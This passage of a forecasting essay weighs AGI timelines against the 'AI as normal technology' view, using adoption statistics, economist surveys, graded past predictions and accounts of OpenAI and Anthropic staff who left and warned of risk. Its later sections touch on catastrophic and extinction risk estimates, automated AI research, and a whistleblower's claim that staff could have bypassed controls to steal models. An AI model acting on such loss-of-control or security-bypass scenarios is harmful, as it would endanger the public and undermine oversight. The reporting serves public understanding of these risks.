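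The claim about learning on the job is the hardest to test, because most benchmarks start the AI afresh on every task. In METR's timings, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers, which suggests that experience matters a great deal. An AI can make up for some of its lack of experience by keeping notes or reading a project's whole history, and its developer can retrain it on records of past work. These methods aren't quite how a person learns a job, but they might be good enough.

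AI's successes in mathematics fit Erdil and Besiroglu's first reason more than they count against it, since the two expected AI to be strong in mathematics. Their doubt that research will speed itself up looks weaker now that METR has estimated a substantial acceleration at Anthropic.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on any missing ability. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal: enormously important, and subject to the same slow process of adoption as other technologies. They divide that process into four stages. The table follows Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, with the delays matched to the stages they mainly affect:

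| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps users | Making a capable model reliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps for themselves | Surveys | Learning to use it, and safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, and changing laws and norms |

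Law shows why progress at one stage doesn't guarantee progress at the next. AI could pass the bar exam years ago, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. Lawyers can't rely on an AI product until it stops inventing cases. They then have to learn which tasks to give it, and it is much better suited to summarising and searching documents than to exercising judgment. Even then, opposing sides may use their higher productivity to produce longer filings, without benefiting anyone.

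Narayanan adds that slow adoption can hold back invention. AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet, so it now has to learn by doing, which requires people to use it. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason.

Jobs may also involve more than the individual tasks that make them up. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Projections still show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan doesn't attribute this to any particular ability in which radiologists beat AI.

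The main historical precedent for slow change is the electrification of factories. DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, drawing on the work of the economic historian Paul David, recounts that inventors had the dynamo in the 1870s but American factories took nearly half a century to reorganise around it. A steam-powered factory had one big engine turning a long shaft, with belts running from the shaft to each machine. Owners at first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which gained them little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up cheaper, single-storey buildings.

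Buteau writes in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* that electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1899. Electrification reached the halfway mark about forty years after the electrical age began. Productivity growth then rose by five percentage points in the decade after 1919, and David linked the rise to the spread of separate electric motors.

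In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. Better AI can't by itself reform a licensing system or make a hospital trust it, because those obstacles are outside the AI. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone knows the drawbacks of the delay and better technology has long existed.

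### How fast are people adopting AI?

Measured simply by the share of people who use it, generative AI has spread quickly, but not at an unprecedented rate. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) puts that share at 39% to 45% of American adults five to six years after the technology's introduction. Household internet access was about as widespread after five years, while the personal computer took 22 years to reach that level and electricity took 26. Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. According to *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025), only about 7% of American firms used AI in early 2025, and use was far more common in information technology than in construction.

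Narayanan and Kapoor object to counting users at all. ChatGPT, often cited for its growth in its first two months, took about a year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. In a follow-up essay, they also note that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. In 2024, 12% of American doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up one percentage point from 2023. These numbers are old by the standards of AI, and OpenAI sharply increased the use of reasoning models in 2025 by having ChatGPT select them automatically. The episode shows that habits change slowly, but that a company can sometimes bypass them with one update.

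Hours of use are more informative than numbers of users. Narayanan cites an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, raising labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. Those figures imply a simple sum:

gain in productivity ≈ share of hours assisted × share of time saved in them,

with a quarter of the time saved. Even if AI assisted 40% of all working hours by 2050, saving a quarter of the time would raise productivity by only about 10%, or 0.4 percentage points a year. That would be welcome, but nothing like an industrial revolution.

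The estimate changes greatly if AI does whole jobs. If it did half of all work unaided, output per hour of human work would double. So the slow forecast depends at least as much on AI remaining mostly an assistant as on how many people use it.

### Jobs and growth so far

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* reports the results of two careful studies of employment that seem to disagree. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by 16% relative to other workers, mainly where AI replaces work instead of assisting with it. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours two years after adoption, and could rule out effects larger than 2%.

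However, the Danish data show a similar drop among young workers. Humlum and Vestergaard don't find it concentrated in the firms that adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Their study also covers the years of chatbots, before agents could do a week's work. Factories would also have shown little effect two years after their first electric motor, so both sides should expect a small early effect.

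AI shows up in growth figures mostly as spending. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) estimates that spending on AI added 0.4 percentage points to American growth in 2025. A new data centre counts towards GDP when a company builds it, whether or not it later makes anyone more productive. The spending is evidence that investors expect a transformation, but it provides little evidence of whether one has started.

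### What do economists forecast?

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents estimated the probability that AI's capabilities in 2030 would best match a slow, moderate or rapid scenario. They then forecast the economy based on their overall beliefs, and again assuming each scenario in turn.

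The rapid scenario is very rapid. AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, completes years of research in months or days and writes prize-winning books, while robots can work in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Economists gave this a 14% chance, the moderate scenario 47% and the slow one 39%. These are the median forecasts of annual American growth, averaged over the five years before each date:

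| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists expect AI to make little difference overall to economic growth, which was 2.4% in the five years to 2025. Even in the rapid scenario, they forecast growth close to that of the post-war boom. The most common reason they gave was that technology spreads slowly and unevenly, and many cited electricity, cars and personal computers as examples. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

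But slow adoption can't fully explain the 2050 figure. In the rapid scenario, AI and robots have outperformed people for about twenty years by 2050. If AI followed electricity's timetable, the 2040s would correspond to the 1920s, when growth in factory productivity rose by five percentage points. The economists expect growth to rise by about one point. Either they think the other obstacles are very large, or some of them didn't take the scenario literally. A world in which machines do nearly everything is hard to imagine, and the survey already took eight hours on average.

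Economic models give widely different estimates of AI's effect on growth. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, and Anton Korinek, whose model of a world with AGI allows productivity growth above 18% a year. Much of the gap comes from their starting assumptions, since Acemoglu assumes that AI can profitably take over only a small share of tasks and Korinek assumes that it can take over nearly all of them. Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds to explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

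Karger and colleagues found that learning how capable AI had become would leave most of economists' uncertainty about growth in place. The median economist forecasts growth to 2030 of 2.0% in the slow scenario and 3.3% in the rapid one, a difference of 1.3 points. Within the rapid scenario alone, the typical economist's 80% range runs from 1.2% to 5.5%. These results contradict Cunningham's 2025 argument that better forecasts of AI might bring economists closer to agreement.

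The survey has obvious weaknesses. Only about 3% of the experts invited completed it, and just two of the economists who did were among the prominent figures, such as Nobel laureates, whom the researchers had tried to recruit. It also closed before much of the progress made in 2026. In its slow scenario for 2030, AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and AI appears to have passed that level already. But all three scenarios also cover robots, science and creative work, so progress in software alone doesn't show which will fit best.

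### Is electricity the right comparison?

Critics of the slow view reply that nobody has to rebuild a factory to install software. Delays have also been getting shorter. According to the IMF (2025), information technology raised productivity faster than steam did, and by an unprecedented amount. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a follow-up essay that a new AI capability can now reach hundreds of millions of people at once, and that this makes AI feel different from earlier technologies. But they think this reach has sped up adoption only slightly, because people still need to learn what AI is good for and organisations still need to change.

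AI might do some of that work itself, which is part of Sarma and colleagues' case for fast adoption. An AI agent could connect old databases, rewrite procedures and train staff. The more it can do with the email and spreadsheets employees already use, the less an organisation has to redesign. New companies could also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones.

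AI would shorten some delays in its own adoption much more than others. Suppose an industry needs twenty years to adopt AI, ten to reorganise and ten to change laws and professional rules. If AI made the reorganising five times faster but did nothing for the rules, adoption would still take twelve years, and the industry would still be adopting AI in the mid-2030s. Adoption could be much faster where there are few rules, as in most software and marketing.

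*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay by oliviahelens, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in expecting the labour market to still be recognisable in 2035. But it argues that gradual effects at first don't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

Some dangers also require very little adoption. One group of attackers with a capable enough system could shut down a power grid before most offices had started using AI. Automating AI research requires only a few companies to change how they work, and those companies adopt AI faster than anyone. The delays that prevent sudden change in places like hospitals therefore don't protect the rest of the world from what happens inside AI companies.

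Narayanan and Kapoor believe people can keep control of advanced AI without a scientific breakthrough, and they recommend making society more resilient. This argument is separate from their economic one, and they point out that a reader can consistently accept their view of the economy and reject their view of the risks. Such a reader could expect ordinary economic growth in 2030 and still be very worried about the risks from AI in 2028.

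### What would count against each view?

Narayanan and Kapoor say their thesis is about adoption, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. That's consistent, but it means that most AI news can't test the thesis. They have made some predictions that can be tested, including that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events. If AI only matched such teams, that wouldn't refute the prediction, but a clear and lasting lead would. They also acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself.

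According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan told the magazine *Asterisk* that a fairly general personal assistant that worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment. That test is due now, and it depends on whether such an assistant works reliably for ordinary people, which sales figures alone can't show.

For the economy, the following observations would be more telling than another benchmark:

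- **Against slow adoption:** AI does whole jobs in regulated professions within a few years of becoming able to, or productivity growth stays several points above normal after leaving out the construction of data centres.
- **Against fast adoption:** firms have cheap, reliable AI that matches their staff for five years or more, and still use it mainly as an assistant.
- **Against a missing ability:** an AI placed in an unfamiliar job improves over several months about as much as a new employee would, without its developer retraining it.
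- **Against near dates for AGI:** AI keeps improving at mathematics and code while its judgment, its work with robots and its learning on the job stay roughly where they are, despite several more years of growth in computing power.

Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers for rethinking long timelines: AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. A one-week time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, the latest reported pace, would reach four weeks around the middle of 2027. Growth figures for 2027 will be much less useful, because forecasters who expect transformation in 2030 and those who expect it in 2060 could both predict ordinary growth that year.

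## How accurate have these forecasts been?

It is too early to judge a forecast that puts AGI in 2030, but people can check old predictions whose dates have passed and recent forecasts of nearer-term results such as test scores and revenue. For decades, early dates predicted for human-level AI have passed without it arriving. Over the past two years, however, most forecasters have underestimated near-term results.

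### Was human-level AI always twenty years away?

The best-known study of the older record is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). It used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint where the predictor had given a range. Experts' dates often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts and those of 15 predictions that had already failed.

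The comparison between experts and others turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The paper had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" instead of, say, a model or an argument. An expert who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and people such as Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec appeared on both sides. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by type of predictor:

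| Predictor | 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Among the groups, the people trying to build AGI expected it soonest. That doesn't show that they knew more, because someone who expects AGI soon has a better reason to work on it. The groups are also small.

The cluster at around twenty years remains after the correction, at least among AGI researchers and futurists. One cynical explanation is that predictors choose twenty years because it is close enough to make their work sound important and too far away for anyone to hold them to it. A rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, fit the data poorly, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI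 Predictions* reports that older and newer predictions were spread out in much the same way, which is weak evidence that the predictors weren't learning much from events. A forecast can still turn out right even if earlier forecasts of the same length were wrong. A 2012 prediction of 16 to 25 years gives 2028 to 2037, a range that includes many of today's forecasts.

The 15 failures are less informative than they look. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every predicted date that had passed by then was bound to be wrong, while a 1965 prediction of 2040 could not yet have failed.

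Armstrong and Sotala's other argument, that forecasters of AGI get almost no feedback, doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Some forecasters now get more feedback, because surveys and standing panels also ask about the next year or two.

### Eighteen months of low forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. The forecasts came from superforecasters, the public, AI experts, the heads of AI companies and Todd himself. Many of the questions came from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a similar set of competitive programming problems.

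| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
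| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders mostly overestimated it, but only slightly. According to Todd, anyone who took what company leaders said would happen in six months and allowed six to 18 months for it would have been fairly accurate.

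The largest error was about mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it. He did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

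Todd gives two reasons why he forecast too low. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many forecasts assumed a rate between the old trend and the new one. The other reason is that exponential growth is easy to underestimate. A score that doubles every six months goes from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32% in two years. Someone who saw the first step as a gain of two points, and expected two more every six months, would forecast 10%.

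Todd was assessing his own forecasts, and he had already published a case for AGI by 2030, so a finding that even the optimists were too cautious favors his position. To his credit, he reports the misses. Two of five formal forecasts were too low, with outcomes outside his stated range, and a forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

A bigger problem is that the rows of the table aren't independent. The same few models got better at problems with checkable answers, which raised the mathematics score, the programming score and the time horizon together, so these results are closer to one surprise than to three. Most forecasters, including Todd, did correctly expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

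### Who got 2025 right?

A different group did much better on similar questions. Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025 in a survey run by AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. These were their median forecasts:

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
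|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is the human experts' baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

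The claim that "almost everyone" underestimated AI is true partly because of who was on the panels. A group of mostly junior AI enthusiasts expected fast progress in 2025, and its FrontierMath forecast for the end of that year was almost exactly right. Later in 2025, Todd's FrontierMath forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 still counted as bullish on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. However, the enthusiasts' forecasts covered only 2025, before the steepest part of the rise.

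Even the enthusiasts underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, but this explains only some of the error. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024, and tripling that would still have given only $19 billion. The group also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical and biological risk from its models to "high", which it did. Forecasters had much better trends to extend for benchmarks than for AI's effects on the world.

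The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own annual predictions, made between 2018 and 2025, as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It's hard to say whether a 48% hit rate is good, because the predictions had no probabilities attached and anyone can raise a hit rate by making safer predictions.

### Grading *AI 2027*

A detailed scenario offers many more things to check than a date does. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) calculated that overall, reality was moving at about 0.65 times the pace of the AI 2027 scenario. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given 0.75, but seven of them were about computing power and the group didn't want those to dominate.

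At 0.65x, an event that the scenario put 21 months after publication, in January 2027, would take 32 months and happen in December 2027. The misses and hits were uneven:

- **Software bugs.** The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- **Money.** OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
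- **The race.** The leading company was supposed to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The group put the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two.
- **Research speed.** AI was speeding up research less than the story said, mostly because the group had overestimated the speed-up at the starting point.
- **Time horizon.** Progress was at 1.04x or 0.66x, depending on the comparison.

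There are two values for the time horizon because the graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error. METR's measurements were on pace with the underlying model but well behind the published curve. Grading the published curve seems fairer because it is the one readers saw.

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90%. Some of this improvement may come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the bad miss on software bugs, and some of the predictions about computing power. But events had also caught up with the scenario to some extent. Todd notes that the scenario's leading company earned $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. The clearest misses for mid-2026 were political. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects into one, and AI was much less prominent in opinion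 polls than the scenario had predicted.

The group's newer model has already had one bad result. In August, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive inputs, it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7x by November. Lifland and colleagues then derived a 1.7x speed-up from METR's rough estimate for Anthropic, and the group had to explain why its model, one of the most bullish in the field, was too cautious.

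### The essay from 2021

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests largely on an earlier piece, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Clara Collier, an editor at the magazine *Asterisk*, went through it with him. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), they credit it with several good calls:

- Companies would spend over $100 million on training a model in 2023 and earn it back.
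- The United States would restrict chip exports to China (in 2024, according to the essay; it actually happened in 2022).
- By 2025 the exciting work would be in letting models run longer before answering, in teams that check each other's work.
- AI assistants would finally arrive in 2026, without any visible effect on GDP.

Kokotajlo was good at working out what the technology would allow next, but worse at guessing what governments, campaigns and companies would do with it. His essay predicted floods of AI propaganda, followed by an internet that splits into separate systems for different political groups, and neither happened on anything like that scale. It also predicted that new chip factories would open too soon. He got some technical details wrong too. He thought companies would train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, code and web research.

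Astral Codex Ten said that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" read like a slightly garbled history of the following four years. That is impressive, but readers know about the essay because it came true, while other 2021 forecasts about 2026 that turned out wrong get little attention. Kokotajlo says that he was somewhat lucky with the exact years and that some of his predictions were too vague to judge.

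### Company leaders against their own words

*2025 in AI predictions*, a compilation of public claims, gives a less favourable picture of the optimists than Todd does. It grades twelve predictions about 2025. Ten were wrong, and nine of those were too optimistic. Elon Musk, for example, said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". The compiler warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from it, so the sample doesn't represent forecasters in general, though it does give reason to be cautious about the claims that get repeated.

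Some of these forecasts were off by months. One of the twelve gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and an OpenAI system did so nine months late. Others were further off, such as Musk's 2025 forecast that AI would be "smarter than any human at anything" that year or "next year for sure". With four weeks of 2026 left, AI is still worse than experienced researchers at judging which research proposals are worth pursuing.

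AI company leaders have also been too cautious. In 2025 OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. By the autumn of 2026, its models had far exceeded this forecast in mathematics.

The most closely watched forecast is Anthropic's. In March 2025 the company told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can use a computer as a remote worker would. It would complete tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, and millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed.

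That leaves room for argument, so Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned the prediction into a test. AI meeting the description should be able to do virtually all of three things: AI research, the remote part of scientific research in most fields, and most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of them by July 2027, the prediction has failed. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the piece, gave the prediction a 6% chance in late 2025. He read Anthropic's confidence as about 50%, in which case one failed prediction would not count heavily against the company's forecasting.

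Greenblatt also worked backwards from March 2027 to set out what should happen before then, so his forecast can be checked early. Engineers appear to be speeding up sooner than he forecast. His timeline needed them to be almost three times as fast in June 2026, and Anthropic's staff had reported 4x in April, though such reports probably run high. AI's ability to work independently is far behind his timeline. By September 2026, AI was supposed to be completing most engineering tasks that take a person many months. In October, OpenAI's agents finished an estimated 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that researchers gave them.

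AI already meets parts of the definition, including proving unsolved theorems and working alone for days. It does not yet have Nobel-level ability across most fields, and METR found that AI at Anthropic still mostly helps people instead of replacing them. Anthropic's predicted date will probably turn out to be too early. But Greenblatt's alternative forecast underestimated the pace of progress. The trend he preferred implied a 50% time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026, and the latest reported figure is about a working week.

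Amodei's wording has changed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he called powerful AI likely if present trends continue "for only a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. He doesn't present this as a change.

In March 2025 Amodei also predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* and Redwood Research both judged that this didn't happen. The prediction more or less came true later, and in June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI produces most of the code at major AI companies. But the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up work. In autumn 2025 AI was probably already writing most of Anthropic's code, and staff reported working only 20–40% faster.

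### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Forecasters who publish every revision give critics more to work with, and the AI Futures Project has published more than most. These are Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, in the sense of TED-AI. Those up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's own history, and those for April 2026 apply the shift of about a year and a half that it reported that month:

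| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

In 2018 Kokotajlo had started with a much later date, roughly 2070. In 2021 Lifland forecast 2060, partly because he suspected that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early dates and so discounted what they said. A year later he brought his date forward by ten years after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks.

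Both moved their forecasts later during 2025. Kokotajlo did so in February, mainly because of an argument developed by Lifland and a colleague about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. Lifland did so in July, because of corrections to their model and METR's experiment in which AI slowed developers down. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also lowered its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028, because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress that had seemed plausible. The podcaster Rob Wiblin recalls that opinion swung towards early dates after the first reasoning models, and that by the end of 2025 many people expected a longer wait than they had before those models came out (Wiblin, 2026).

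In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reversed direction and moved its forecasts earlier, citing new models that had stayed on the faster trend in METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They also cited the sudden popularity of coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. In November the group moved its forecasts much further in response to METR's findings at Anthropic. Its members now give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. A member at 65% has a median in 2027, which is earlier than Kokotajlo's was when *AI 2027* came out.

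Forecasters should change their forecasts when evidence arrives, and these two gave reasons each time. A run of changes in the same direction is more worrying, because a forecaster who can predict the next revision should have made it already. Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in sixteen, so this is weak evidence that he was reacting too slowly. The swing of 2025 and 2026 looks more like overreaction, with a few disappointing months moving the date later and a few impressive ones moving it back.

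### Does skill at forecasting benchmarks carry over to AGI?

Epoch AI's review split the 421 forecasters into those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The first group forecast higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The second group's slight lead could easily be chance. Accuracy in that survey is therefore almost no help in judging which group is right about HLMI.

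Two people can agree on how fast benchmark scores will rise but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Ege Erdil as an example. Suppose that one forecaster expects AGI in 2029, another expects it in 2045, and both give a 60% chance that FrontierMath scores will pass 90% in 2026. If the scores do pass 90%, both forecasters deserve credit, but the result doesn't change the odds between 2029 and 2045. Only a question on which the two disagreed could change those odds.

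The 2054 forecast for mathematics is harder to dismiss, because it was 28 years too late about something that once seemed among the hardest kinds of human thinking. That is a good reason to distrust the same researchers' other distant dates, though those dates aren't necessarily 28 years too late as well. A year earlier, AI Impacts' respondents had put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2047, so researchers apparently expected machines to match people at everything first and solve a famous problem some years later. Instead, AI solved the famous problem while it was still mediocre at much ordinary work. The researchers were wrong about the order as well as the speed, and an error about the order could make HLMI either nearer or further away than they thought.

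Even the arrival of AGI will be only weak evidence of who forecasts best, because it can happen only once and the better forecaster may do worse on a single event. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2029 and another gives 30%. If it arrives by then, the evidence favours the first by two to one. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by 70 to 40, which is a slightly smaller ratio.

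## What part do current and former AI company staff play?

Many of the best-known forecasts come from current and former staff of the companies building the most advanced AI. They see models before release and know what their company will try next, so they may have evidence that outside forecasters lack. Many also own shares that gain value when people expect AGI soon, and some took their jobs because they already expected AGI soon.

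### The OpenAI departures of 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo's work at OpenAI included forecasting the future of AI. He resigned in April 2024 because, according to his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly and wanted to speak more freely about where the industry was heading.

OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company or admit that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose all the shares they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars, according to a report by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

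After Piper's report came out in May 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He conceded that the exit documents had contained such a provision, but said he hadn't known about it and was embarrassed, according to *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. OpenAI then promised not to cancel vested shares and to release former staff from the agreements that bound only them. Kokotajlo's refusal may therefore have cost him much less than he expected at the time. He went on to found the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* a year later.

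Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, reportedly for leaking. He said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the alleged leak was a planning document about safety, which he had shown to three outside researchers for comment. In June he published *Situational Awareness*, which argues that AGI could arrive by 2027. He then started an investment fund of the same name that bets on the AI boom, so he profits if he is right and probably also if enough other investors come to believe him.

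William Saunders left OpenAI's superalignment team in February 2024 after three years at the company. That spring he answered "no comment" when asked why he had resigned. In September, in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) called it plausible that AGI could be built in as little as three years and said he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions about it on its own. He also disclosed that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. In remarks quoted by the blogger Haggstrom, he put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years at 10% or more, and mentioned similar talk inside OpenAI.

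After Saunders resigned and before he testified, he, Kokotajlo and eleven others signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter asking AI companies to let staff speak about risks. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously, which suggests they did not feel free to do so. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any AI company to sign by name.

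The letter contained no date for AGI and few facts about the companies. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. It added that the agreements the letter complained of might explain why the charges included so few specifics.

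### The warnings of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, aged 27, after three years training large models there and at OpenAI. In posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He wrote that some people working on AI thought it could threaten human life by the end of the decade, but he gave no date of his own.

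According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate, rather than fake, given the competitive pressure on it. Coxon also said that researchers who see the dangers carry on because they think a rival will move faster if they stop.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, although they apparently agree about the danger.

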